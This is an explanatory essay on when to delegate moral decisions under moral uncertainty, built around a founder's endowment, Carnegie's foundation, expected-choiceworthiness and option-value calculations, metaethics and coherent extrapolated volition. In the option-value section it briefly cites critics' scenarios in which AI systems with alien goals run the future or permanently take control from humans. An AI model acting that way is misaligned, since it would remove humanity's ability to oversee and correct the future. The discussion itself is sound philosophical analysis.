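# Delegating decisions under moral uncertainty and changing values

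## The choice between deciding now and leaving the decision to others

A person or group faces the problem of delegation under moral uncertainty when they have a morally important decision to make, doubt their own moral views, and could leave the decision to someone who would make it later. The later decision-maker may understand ethics better, but may also simply want different things. Anyone who endows a charity or drafts a constitution faces a form of this problem. The principal is the person or group that now holds the decision. The later agent is whoever would decide if the principal delegates, which could be a future self, a trustee, a later generation or an AI system.

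Suppose a founder's endowment will pay for either Project X, which would relieve severe poverty, or Project Y, which would improve the conditions of farmed animals. She can fund one today, or she can invest the money and leave the choice to trustees who will meet in fifty years. She has studied both projects and knows roughly what each would achieve, but she cannot say which is better because she does not know how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a person's.

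The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie left such decisions to others in 1911, when he set up the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation meant to outlast him. His letter of gift, quoted in *Transparency and Accomplishment* (Gregorian, 2003), gave the trustees "full authority to change policy or causes hitherto aided". His stated reason was that conditions on earth inevitably change, which is a reason about facts. The founder in the example has a further reason not to decide now, because her values may be wrong.

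### Moral uncertainty

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory or which values are correct, and a person can have it while knowing all the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if she knows exactly what each purchase would do, she may not know whether she has to give the money away, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

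People can find it hard to tell whether their doubt is factual or moral. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who is sure that it is wrong to eat an animal if it is a person, but is unsure whether a chicken is a person. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. They conclude that the same decision rule should apply to both kinds of uncertainty, since it would be bizarre if whether she should eat chicken depended on which kind she had.

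The difference between factual and moral uncertainty matters a good deal for delegation. Fifty years of science might establish what hens feel but leave open how much their feelings should count. A trustee can also learn new facts while keeping all of the founder's values, but she cannot learn that those values were mistaken without coming to hold different ones. A founder who wants moral improvement from her trustees therefore has to accept that their values will change, even though she would fear that change if she thought her own values were right.

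Disagreement between people is different from uncertainty. Two trustees who are each certain of conflicting views have a conflict to settle, perhaps by a vote, but neither is in doubt. A founder working alone may be full of doubt with nobody to disagree with. Disagreement can still be evidence that people should be less certain. MacAskill and colleagues argue that when equally intelligent, well-read and reflective people take opposite sides on a moral question, each should allow a reasonable chance that the other side is right. They also cite research on overconfidence, in which people who claim 98 per cent certainty are wrong about 30 per cent of the time. That research uses questions with checkable answers, but it plausibly extends to ethics, since it is hard to see why people would judge their own reliability better when nobody can check their answers.

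### Credence and choiceworthiness

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory supports an option. Where theories are precise enough for numbers to represent this, the expected choiceworthiness of an option A is the sum over theories of the credence in each theory times the choiceworthiness that the theory gives to A:

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

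Here C(T₁) is the credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to that theory. MacAskill and colleagues defend choosing the option with the highest total as the default rule.

They work through a case close to the endowment. The head of a foundation has $10 million for either malaria prevention or campaigns to get laying hens out of cages. She believes that $100 buys one year of healthy human life, or else a cage-free year for 3,800 hens. She has credence 0.99 in a theory on which cage-free conditions are worth nothing, and 0.01 in a theory on which a cage-free year for one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. Malaria prevention is worth 100,000 healthy years on both theories, so that is its expected choiceworthiness. The campaigns would reach 380 million hens, which is worth nothing on the first theory and 3.8 million healthy years on the second:

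EC(campaigns) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 3,800,000 = 38,000

Malaria prevention wins, but by a smaller margin than odds of 99 to 1 would suggest. If her credence in the second theory rose from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent, the campaigns would win instead. A later agent who was only slightly more doubtful would reverse the decision, even without converting to animal ethics.

The sum also depends on a common scale. The head of the foundation assumes that a healthy human year is worth the same on both theories, but she doesn't have to. If ordinary morality gives animal welfare one ten-thousandth of the weight of human welfare, MacAskill and colleagues point out, there are two natural ways to reach a view that weighs them equally. One raises the value of animal welfare ten-thousandfold, and the other lowers the value of human welfare by the same factor. Someone who neglects animals risks a grave wrong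 on the first version, while very little is at stake on the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats such comparisons as a central problem in the field, and some philosophers prefer rules that avoid them.

Others think that the founder's moral doubts have no bearing on what she ought to do. According to the encyclopedia entry, Weatherson, Harman and Hedden all defend versions of this view. They hold that the right choice depends on the true moral principles and on the agent's beliefs about non-moral matters, but not on her beliefs about morality. If X is the better project, she should fund X, and her doubt is not in itself a reason to wait. But she cannot follow this advice without knowing which principles are true. MacAskill and colleagues also give a case in which moral doubt seems to matter. Jane would enjoy the foie gras and the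 risotto equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but she is not sure. It would be odd to say that she has no reason to order the risotto.

### Who would decide later

The principal keeps more control over some later agents than others, depending on whether she can choose them, instruct them, and take the decision back.

A principal cannot choose her future self, and her plans will bind it only loosely, but she can decide early if she starts to dislike how she is changing. She has less control over a later generation. She can influence it through laws, institutions and books, but she cannot select its members or take back the decision once she is dead. The people who deploy an AI system can choose and instruct it, and they can take back the decision as long as they can still overrule the system or switch it off.

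A founder who leaves decisions to trustees is also delegating to a later generation, though she has more control at first. She can pick the first trustees, write them a deed and keep a right to intervene while she lives. Carnegie did much of this. Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Carnegie Corporation Turns 100* describes his first trustees as close associates, one of whom, Henry Pritchett, later remarked that Carnegie had "simply incorporated himself". But a founder controls only the first appointments. Boards of this sort choose their own successors, so after fifty years the members may owe their places to trustees the founder never met.

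A founder's instructions can outlast the trustees he appoints, but they have to be vague to do so. Carnegie Dunfermline and Hero Fund Trusts' *Letters to Andrew Carnegie* quotes Carnegie's founding letter to the trust for his native town, in which he asked the trustees to "bring more of sweetness and light" and to make life there happier. An aim that broad can survive a century of changed conditions because it leaves the trustees to work out what happiness requires.

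### How values come to differ

Value change is any difference between the principal's values now and the later agent's values when it decides. A change of policy does not by itself show that values have changed. In 1917, while Carnegie was still alive, his trustees stopped paying for library buildings, the work he was best known for. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, Pritchett had commissioned a report from a Cornell economist, partly because some communities hardly used their libraries, and the report favoured "efficient library service" over more construction. Someone with exactly Carnegie's values could have drawn the same conclusion from those facts. But Pritchett had already written in 1916, in a passage Gregorian quotes, that the trustees should ask whether they could do more about the nation's pressing questions than by giving "library buildings and church organs". That looks more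 like a difference in values, and it suggests the report may have supported a conclusion Pritchett already favoured.

Values can change in three ways. People change their minds after encountering a relevant argument or experience. Circumstances change people's values without giving them any reason to think differently, as when someone grows rich, falls ill or gets used to holding office. And new people replace old ones, which may change the values that guide decisions even if no individual's values have changed.

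The first two are hard to separate in practice, as Carnegie's own case shows. In essays he began publishing in 1889, he wrote that to leave a fortune at death and "place upon others the burden of the work" was to do nothing worthy. In 1911 he did just that. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, his biographers disagree about why. He may have wanted to spare his wife the task or avoid legal complications over bequests, and the appeal of a kind of immortality may have played a part. Any of these motives would explain the change, but none is a reason to think his earlier view was false.

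It is easier to see when successors replace a donor's values, as they did at the Carnegie Corporation. Carnegie had regarded philanthropy as an alternative to government that would keep the public sector from growing in harmful ways. By the 1960s, about fifty years after his gift, other people ran the Corporation, and according to Philanthropy Roundtable, they used its money to help government overcome the limitations of philanthropy. In 1972, a study funded by the Corporation argued for "what other countries usually call socialism".

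A change in values is moral learning if it brings them closer to what is correct, or to what the principal would accept on reflection. Any other change is value drift. How a change came about does not determine which kind it is. A clever but bad argument can change someone's values for the worse, and a person can learn compassion from an illness when they would never have reasoned their way to it.

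Whether the Corporation learned or drifted is therefore open to dispute. Philanthropy Roundtable presents the turn towards government as a significant departure from Carnegie's understanding of philanthropy. Gregorian, who was president of the Corporation when he wrote, presents the trustees' freedom to change course as something Carnegie wanted. The two accounts are compatible, because Carnegie did authorise his trustees to depart from his views, but this does not show that the changes they made were right.

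### Deciding now is also a bet

A decision left to a later agent benefits from whatever that agent has learned but suffers from any drift in its values. Funds designed for the far future face this trade-off. Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, runs a fund that invests now and gives later. The rationale, given in its *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season*, is that a donor who wants to improve the world as much as possible may do better to invest first. *Long term investment fund at Founders Pledge*, a plan for such a fund, proposes a fixed legal objective that would guard against value drift while leaving room for new moral insights. As a starting point, it suggests providing "maximum benefit to all sentient beings", wherever and whenever they exist. This objective leaves a great deal open, but it does require counting hens if they are sentient. A founder who adopted it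 while unsure whether hens matter would already have answered part of the question she meant to delegate.

A founder who distrusts her successors could spend all the money on X today, but she would then be betting that her present credences are good enough to act on permanently. MacAskill and colleagues think history makes this a poor bet. Every past generation committed terrible wrongs, such as slavery, on the basis of false moral views, and it would be very surprising if the present one were the first to have even broadly the correct outlook. The founder's suspicion of her trustees also applies to her, since her values, like theirs, are partly shaped by peers and upbringing. However, the same history should temper her hopes for the trustees, because it does not guarantee that the next generation will err less.

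The bet also depends on factual questions. In *Summary*, a short guide to a paper by William MacAskill, Harris notes that a dollar growing at 5 per cent a year becomes about $17,000 in 200 years, which gives donors who do not care when they do good a strong reason to wait. That reason would weaken if today's opportunities were far better than later ones. MacAskill's paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that the present is probably not so exceptional, but identifies two worldviews on which it would be. One is the Value Lock-in view, on which some set of values may soon become permanent. If that view is right, the wiser trustees the founder is waiting for may be unable to change anything important by the time they meet.

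Putting the question off does not help either. If the founder dies without spending the money or leaving instructions, her heirs or a court will decide what happens to it, and she will have delegated the decision to people she did not choose.

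## What is gained by leaving a moral decision for later

The founder gains by waiting only if her trustees might choose a different project from the one she would fund today, and be right to do so. Decision analysts have a standard method for working out how much new facts are worth to someone making a choice, and it also works for moral arguments.

### The value of moral information

Moral information is any evidence or argument that should shift a person's credences between moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues count experiences and intuitions as well as philosophical arguments. They introduce their method for valuing such information with an ice-cream seller who has to decide whether to reserve a beach stall for $10. He will take in $50 if the day is sunny and nothing if it rains, and he thinks the two equally likely. Reserving the stall has an expected profit of $15, so he would reserve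 it without a forecast. A perfect forecast would save him the $10 fee if it rained and change nothing if it was sunny. With a one-half chance of rain, the forecast is worth $5 to him.

The moral version replaces money with choiceworthiness. Write I₁, I₂ and so on for the possible results of an inquiry, and EC(A | I₁) for the expected choiceworthiness of option A under the credences that the principal would have after result I₁. The value of the inquiry is then

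V(I) = [C(I₁) × max EC(A | I₁) + C(I₂) × max EC(A | I₂) + …] − max EC(A)

Here C(I₁) is her present credence that the inquiry will have result I₁, and "max" is the value of the best available option. The bracket is the value she can expect if she inquires before choosing, and the formula subtracts the value she can expect if she chooses at once.

MacAskill and colleagues apply this to the head of the foundation with $10 million, for whom malaria prevention had an expected value of 100,000 healthy years and the cage-free campaigns 38,000. If she could learn the truth about hens, there is a 99 per cent chance she would find that the campaigns are worthless, which would not change her decision. There is a 1 per cent chance she would find that they are worth 3.8 million healthy years, in which case switching to them would gain 3.7 million. The expected gain from learning the truth is therefore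 37,000 healthy years, which malaria prevention would provide for $3.7 million. So she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for the answer, or 27 per cent of her budget if she cannot raise more than the $10 million.

Ethical inquiry never delivers certainty, so a realistic figure has to be lower. She could read the philosophical literature on animals. If the majority opinion of philosophers is right 90 per cent of the time, she has a 10.8 per cent chance of finding that it favours the hens, and most of that chance (9.9 of the 10.8 points) comes from cases where the philosophers are wrong. A favourable verdict would therefore raise her credence only to 8.3 per cent. That is still enough to make the campaigns the better choice, and the reading is worth about $2.3 million. Its value falls quickly as philosophers become less reliable:

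| How often philosophers are right | Her credence after a verdict for the hens | Value of the inquiry | Share of a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $3.7 million | 27% |
| 90% | 8.3% | $2.3 million | 18.5% |
| 75% | 2.9% | $0.3 million | 2.9% |
| 70% | 2.3% | nothing | 0% |

If the inquiry were 70 per cent reliable, a verdict for the hens would make the campaigns worth 87,400 healthy years. That is less than the 100,000 from malaria prevention, so she would fund malaria prevention whatever the verdict. The inquiry loses all its value once its reliability falls to about 73 per cent, even though that is well above chance.

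It is hard to know how reliable moral reflection is. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that a person look at how many months she has spent on an ethical question, how often she changed her mind and how much each change mattered to her decisions. They report the philosopher Christian Tarsney's objection that such changes may be signs of overconfidence. They agree that people often overreact to new moral considerations, but reply that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo also stop people from changing their minds when they should. Both points seem right, so the number of times a person has changed her mind is fairly weak evidence of how reliable her reflection is.

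The formula also assumes that the person who gets the information is perfectly rational and enkratic, meaning that she does what she judges she ought to do. Such a person cannot expect to do worse by inquiring when the inquiry is free, because she will change her decision only when the evidence supports a change. A founder who leaves the decision to trustees has no such guarantee, because they may learn everything she hoped they would and still not act on it.

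### Irreversible decisions and larger menus

An inquiry is useful only if the choice is still open when it ends. Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open because better information may arrive before the decision is due. Economists developed the idea for environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, addressed the complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain matters as certain. They considered a choice between developing land and preserving it. Development is irreversible, but a planner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year.

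Information about the consequences of development may arrive with time, whether or not anyone builds. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning and explains that it gives preservation an extra, positive value, which economists call quasi-option value. A planner who compares the average benefits of developing and preserving, but ignores that she will know more next year, will be too quick to build, even if she is not averse to risk.

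The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The founder's case has all three, since she doubts her values, cannot recover money once spent, and expects her trustees to know more than she does. The terminology can be confusing because writers on investment have their own concept of option value. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) asks how the two concepts are related.

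Moral learning is often not independent in Hanemann's sense. A founder who has never visited a farm may discover what she thinks about hens only by paying for a programme that helps them. She would then learn very little by waiting, but might learn a lot by making a small grant to each project. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard conclusions need to be modified when a planner can develop part of the land instead of all or none of it. The founder can likewise spend some of the endowment now and leave the rest.

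Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, started from people's preferences instead of from the arrival of information. He considered someone who chooses a menu now and will pick one item from it later. She has a preference for flexibility if she ranks every menu at least as high as any smaller menu contained in it. She may even strictly prefer a menu with both X and Y to a menu with either one alone. If she already knew that she would pick X, adding Y would give her nothing, so she behaves as though she were unsure what she will want later. In Kreps's representation, she values a menu by considering how good its best item would be under each set of preferences she might turn out to have, and taking a weighted average.

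*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies similar reasoning to conservation. It finds that when future preferences are uncertain, option value can be a strong reason to conserve natural assets. Under certain conditions, option value has the same effect as discounting future benefits at a lower rate.

These models judge later choices by later preferences. That makes sense for a diner who might want fish tonight, but not for the founder, because if her trustees came to want yachts, the models would count the option to buy them as a benefit. *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space* extends Kreps's analysis to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves and therefore choose a smaller menu, as a founder would if she expected her trustees to buy yachts.

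### The endowment case in numbers

Suppose the founder has credence 0.6 in theory A, on which relieving poverty is what matters, and credence 0.4 in theory B, on which helping farmed animals is what matters. Project X is worth 10 if A is true and 0 if B is true, and Project Y is worth the reverse. Funding X today has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and funding Y has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so deciding now yields at most 6 in expectation.

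Delegating to trustees who always identified the right project would yield 10. If they identified it with probability 0.85, whichever theory is true, delegation would yield 8.5, so the moral information they gain would be worth 2.5. Delegation helps her only if the trustees are right more than 60 per cent of the time, because she already has a 60 per cent chance of being right on her own.

The founder can expect to approve of what such trustees decide, even if they decide against the option she now favours. If she trusted their reliability and learned that they had chosen Y, her credence in theory B should rise from 0.4 to 0.79, and she would choose Y as well.

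But over fifty years the trustees may also come to care about different things. Let d be the probability that by then they have abandoned both concerns and do something worth −10 on either theory, such as lobbying against both foreign aid and animal welfare laws. Delegation now yields

8.5 × (1 − d) − 10 × d = 8.5 − 18.5d

Delegation yields more than 6 only if d is below 2.5 ÷ 18.5, or about 0.135. If d is 0.05, delegation yields about 7.6 and she should delegate. If d is 0.2, it yields 4.8 and she should fund X today. A total risk of 0.135 spread evenly over fifty years is about 0.3 per cent a year. That leaves little room for drift, though how fast values change is an empirical question.

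The break-even point moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Delegation wins while d is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.135 |
| Trustees who keep her concerns are right 95% of the time | 0.179 |
| Trustees who keep her concerns are right 70% of the time | 0.059 |
| The founder's credence in theory A is 0.8 | 0.027 |
| Trustees who abandon her concerns waste the money (worth 0) | 0.294 |

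A founder with credence 0.8 in theory A can get 8 by deciding now, so the trustees can add only 0.5, and even a small risk of drift outweighs that. Doubt about her own values makes delegation attractive. The table also shows that she can accept about twice the risk if the worst her trustees can do is waste the money. This gives her a reason to restrict them, as long as they can still act on what they learn.

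She would lose much less from some changes in the trustees' values. If they lose interest in animals but still care about poverty, they will fund X whatever they learn, and she gets the 6 she could have had by deciding today. If they lose interest in poverty but still care about animals, she gets 4. *The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) describes how a principal who cares about only one good could still gain by leaving the choice to agents who care equally about three, if they know so much more than she does that they would produce more of her good anyway.

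### The cost of delay

People stay poor and hens stay in cages while the trustees wait to meet. Suppose this delay loses c units of value, on the same scale as the projects. Delegating is then better only if d is below (2.5 − c) ÷ 18.5. If c is 1, the break-even point falls from 0.135 to 0.081. If c is above 2.5, she should decide now even if she is sure that the trustees will keep her concerns.

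Delay can also bring a gain because invested money grows. If the endowment doubles in real terms and each dollar still does as much good, delegation yields 2 × (8.5 − 18.5d), which is more than 6 if d is below about 0.30. But growth also gives bad trustees more money to do harm with. If d is above 0.46, the trustees would on average do more harm than good, and a larger endowment would increase the net harm.

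MacAskill and colleagues give an example of how much time it can be worth spending to gain moral information. Sophie, a bright student from a poor family, could become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives, or work for a charity and save 100 lives in developing countries. She is 95 per cent confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as equal benefits to strangers, and 5 per cent confident that they matter equally. The legal career is worth 660 units on both views. The charity career is worth 100 units on the view that favours her family and 10,000 on the impartial view, an average of 595 when weighted by her confidence in each, so on her present credences she should become a lawyer.

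Perfect moral information would have a 5 per cent chance of moving Sophie to a career worth 9,340 more, so it is worth 467. A year of legal work is worth 16.5, so the information is worth about 28 years of that work. If she has only 40 years for both study and work, she should be willing to spend a little over 16 of them studying ethics.

They do not recommend that she do this, because she would probably learn most of what she needs in a few years. They also point out that people often do their most valuable work late in their careers, so if she starts late, she may miss her most valuable years. Some careers may also close to her if she studies for too long. Likewise, the best ways of helping may be gone by the time the founder's trustees act.

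### The argument for civilisation as a whole

Some philosophers apply the same reasoning to humanity. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an extract from Rozendal's thesis *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future* (2019), quotes Nick Bostrom's well-known 2013 version. Bostrom argued that if people are profoundly uncertain about their ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly". He thought the best way to make a valuable future more likely was to ensure that there would be a later humanity with great powers and a tendency to use them wisely. This requires people now to prevent any existential catastrophe, by which he meant the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or a permanent and drastic failure to realise its potential.

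The argument depends on the fact that nobody can reverse human extinction. If humanity survives, however, people keep "the option of letting ourselves go extinct", as MacAskill wrote in 2014 (quoted by Rozendal), or, more realistically, of greatly reducing their numbers. Someone who doubts that the future will be good might therefore want to prevent extinction now and leave the larger question to people who understand it better.

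MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested that humanity should use the time for a "long reflection", in which people work on moral questions before committing to any particular future. MacAskill imagines a large portion of civilisation devoting itself to moral research in *Our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2018). This would be an enormous change, since MacAskill and colleagues estimate that less than 0.05 per cent of the world's yearly product, or at most about $60 billion, goes towards working out what people ought to do. They argue that the return could be very high, because better moral views would improve whatever society did afterwards. They cite Locke, Mill, Marx and Singer as evidence that philosophy can change history, but the inclusion of Marx makes the list better evidence that philosophy has influence than that its influence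 is good.

### Futures in which nobody would use the option

Suppose that if humanity survives, its future will be worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and that extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 7 − 6 = 1. Now suppose that people in the bad future would have a 50 per cent chance of seeing how bad it was and stopping before it had done any harm. The expected value rises to 7 − 3 = 4. If the chance were only 5 per cent, it would rise to 7 − 5.7 = 1.3.

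For someone a little more pessimistic, this difference determines whether survival is worth having. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, survival is worth −2 without the option. A 50 per cent chance of stopping in the bad future raises that to +2, but a 5 per cent chance raises it only to −1.6.

Several critics think that the chance of stopping would be low. Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss this in terms of space colonisation, since most of the beings who might ever live would live in futures where it happens. To call it off for moral reasons, later people would need good enough values, a good understanding of what colonisation would be like, enough unselfishness to resist strong economic incentives, and enough coordination to stop every group from going ahead. Small improvements in each would not help unless people passed a threshold in all four.

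However, people who passed all these thresholds would probably colonise space fairly decently. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, such as AI systems with goals very different from human ones, and those agents would not stop. They illustrate this with made-up numbers for someone whose priority is to prevent suffering. She values colonisation at −10 if good agents carry it out and −100 if indifferent agents do. Good agents who came to share her view would refrain, which would raise the −10 to 0, but the −100 would not change. In a rough model where they put the value of the future between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90 per cent confidence, the option to decide later added only 0.07.

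Rozendal likewise argues that survival has option value only if later people are both able and motivated to change course when the future looks bad. A wise, powerful and well-coordinated humanity would meet both conditions, but its future would be unlikely to look bad.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects these criticisms and two others. Lukas Gloor writes that leaving moral philosophy to later generations protects against suffering "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", when thoughtful altruists are in charge. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events unexpectedly pass a point of no return. Anthony DiGiovanni describes two ways this could happen. People might settle distant parts of space before reflecting enough, and then be too far apart to coordinate on any moral aim. Or AI systems might permanently take control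 from humans.

In the endowment case, d was the same whether theory A or theory B was true, but here the later agents are most likely to fail in the futures where their judgement matters most. A founder would have the same problem if she relied on her trustees to dissolve the fund once it started doing harm, because trustees who let it do harm are the least likely to dissolve it.

Later people might also stop when they should not. Rozendal notes that if a small group of altruists could end humanity when the future looks terrible, a small group of ambitious people may also be able to end it when the future looks excellent. In the example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, each percentage point added to the probability of stopping in the bad future raises the expected value by 0.06, and each point added in the good future lowers it by 0.07. If people were equally likely to stop in both futures,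 it would be better if they did not have the option.

The critics do not claim that option value is zero. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that later agents would meet their conditions in a "not-too-small" fraction of possible futures. They also doubt that the option of giving up space colonisation could have negative value, since people who gave it up for moral reasons would be unlikely to do so just when colonisation would have been good. (This reasoning does not cover Rozendal's ambitious group, whose motives are not moral.) Brauner and Grosse-Holz still conclude that efforts to reduce extinction risk are good in expectation on most of the views they consider, partly because such efforts also prevent lesser catastrophes and encourage cooperation between countries.

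Gloor grants that option value makes preventing extinction "quite a bit" more important, even for people who care most about suffering. Some risk of suffering would remain after a long reflection, and later people might discover considerations that change how everyone thinks about it. He denies that this makes preventing extinction a top priority for someone with a small credence in more optimistic moral views, but he thinks it becomes highly relevant once that credence is reasonably large.

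All of these objections concern extinction. One commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* asked for a different title because readers might conclude that keeping options open never works. Preventing extinction is only one way to keep options open, and the option it preserves, choosing extinction later, is unusually drastic. A country that keeps its elections free and its constitution open to amendment also preserves options, which its citizens can use when things are only somewhat bad, without having to agree to anything so final. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes a related argument that many actions can affect the long-term future in ways other than by changing existential risk, and that an exclusive focus on that risk would make sense if likely futures fell into two classes of sharply different value.

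The reply seems correct, but the value of even milder options depends on who will choose among them. Another commenter on the same post expects that futures under thoughtful human control could still be terrible by his own values, because many people would accept vast suffering in exchange for great goods, or would endorse harsh retribution. He thinks the option value argument works best when he will be the one choosing later, and even then he worries about becoming selfish or losing his ideals. The founder's position is somewhere between these two cases, because her trustees will be other people, but she can choose the first of them and tell them what she was unsure about.

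## When a change of values counts as learning

In the endowment example, the founder gained by waiting because her trustees would identify the right project 85 per cent of the time. This assumes that there is a right project. Whether there is one, and whether other people could know more about it than she does, are questions in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

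### What the trustees could know better

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, there is a fact about how much hens matter, and the trustees can know more about it than the founder does, much as later doctors know more about malaria than earlier ones did. When the trustees disagree with her, she has evidence that she is mistaken.

Realism makes moral learning possible, but it doesn't make it likely. In *Axiological Futurism*, John Danaher points out that even if moral truths never change, people's awareness of them does, and a later generation may be further from the truth than an earlier one. Trustees who found the truth might also ignore it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers two views of moral motivation. Externalists think someone can sincerely believe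 she has a duty and feel no motivation to act on it. Internalists think moral beliefs always motivate to some degree, but if so, people who suspect that morality requires large sacrifices of them have a reason to avoid finding out.

Subjectivists hold that what is valuable for a person depends on her own attitudes. On the simplest version, one outcome is better for her than another if and only if she prefers it. A founder who accepted this would have little to be uncertain about. If her trustees came to prefer Project Y, she would learn about their preferences but not about what she should fund.

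More sophisticated subjectivists say that value depends on what she would prefer after better reflection, for instance once she knew the relevant facts. Her credences of 0.6 and 0.4 then express doubt about what she would prefer after such reflection. The trustees' conclusions are evidence about those preferences only if the trustees reached them by a process she endorses and started from attitudes close enough to hers.

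Suppose they did not, and there is a 60 per cent chance that they will choose Y whatever she would have concluded. Delegation then yields 0.6 × 0.4 × 10 = 2.4 from the cases where they choose X and she would have agreed, plus 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 = 2.4 from the cases where they choose Y and she would have agreed. The total is 4.8, which is less than the 6 she can get by funding X today. The trustees may be thoughtful and well read, but they are answering a different question from hers.

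Constructivists, who fall between these views, hold that moral truths are whatever a certain procedure of practical reasoning would produce. Kantian constructivists think the procedure gives the same results for every rational agent, so the trustees could be ahead of the founder simply because they have carried it further. Others, including Sharon Street, think the results depend on the values a person starts with, so trustees who start with different values could reason perfectly and still reach conclusions that have no authority for the founder.

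### Being unsure about metaethics

Few people can rule out all but one of these views. The founder can weight them by her credences, as she does with moral theories. Say she has credence 0.5 in realism, on which the trustees are right 85 per cent of the time, 0.2 in a constructivism on which they are right 75 per cent of the time, and 0.3 in subjectivism, on which delegation yields 4.8. Then

0.5 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 7.5 + 0.3 × 4.8 = 7.19

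This is still better than 6, but by a smaller margin. If there is also a chance d that the trustees will abandon both concerns and do something worth −10, delegation is better only if d is below about 0.07. The limit was 0.135 when she assumed the trustees could simply be right or wrong.

If realism and subjectivism were the only possibilities and d were zero, she should delegate as long as her credence in realism was above about a third. She might also argue that much more is at stake if realism is true, because only then does anything matter independently of what people want. If the stakes were ten times higher under realism, a credence of 5 per cent in it would be enough.

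She probably should not accept this. Someone who cares about suffering has no obvious reason to care less when she learns that its badness depends on her caring. The multiplier of ten is also as arbitrary as the choices of scale that cause trouble when people compare moral theories, so she should probably distrust any case for delegation that depends on the multiplier.

### Idealised values

Some philosophers explain value in terms of a perfect adviser. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he had full and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and made no mistakes in reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

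David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if people would be disposed to desire to desire it once they had imagined it as fully as possible. Information alone does not meet this condition, since a founder who has read every study of laying hens may never have tried to imagine life in a cage.

If either account is right, the best trustee would be the founder's idealised self, and real trustees would be good to the extent that they decided as that self would. This view appeals to people who doubt realism but still think they can be wrong about their values. It fits Lonnie well, since he already wants to feel better and is only mistaken about how.

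The founder's problem is harder, because more facts may not settle how much weight to give hens. Two versions of her could end up with the same knowledge but different values. One works in poultry sheds for a year before reading any philosophy, and comes to think that any theory that neglects hens must be false. The other starts with the philosophy, adopts a theory that only beings with plans for the future matter much, and regards her later distress in the sheds as a bias to correct. Each can explain why the other went wrong. Appealing to "full information" doesn't settle which of them is right. A being with full information would also be so unlike the founder that she might not recognise its concerns as hers. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that many people would see their fully reflective selves as undesirably alien, and cite an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that develops this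 worry.

Her present views about how to reflect may not settle the matter, because they may conflict, just as her views about hens do. She may admire both compassion and detachment, for example. And if she uses her present views about reflection to settle everything else, she can never discover that they were mistaken. She can't rely on the method her idealised self would choose, because she needs a method before she can say who that self is. Nor is it enough that a method would lead her to endorse it, since many indoctrinated people are grateful for their indoctrination.

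According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, anyone designing such a procedure must decide how to resolve inconsistencies, whether to insist on consistency at all, how much to trust intuitions against simple theories, and how far a person may move from her starting views. Subjectivists cannot appeal to an independent truth to make these choices, so choosing a procedure is itself a value judgement. A deed that tells trustees to "decide as I would on reflection" leaves that judgement to them.

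This is less damaging to delegation than to the theory of value. A theory has to specify the procedure whose results count as correct. The founder only needs a procedure she trusts more than her current judgement, and she may find that most of the ones she takes seriously give the same answer to some questions. If nearly every version of her that these procedures produce would condemn battery cages, she does not have to decide which version is ideal.

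### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, turned this kind of idealisation into a proposal for delegating decisions. He wanted to know what aim programmers should give a superintelligent AI system if they did not trust their own moral views. He proposed that the system work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and then act on those wishes where they agreed. The later agent here is an idealised humanity. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky stressed that the collective volition is not something external that an independent AI tries to satisfy.

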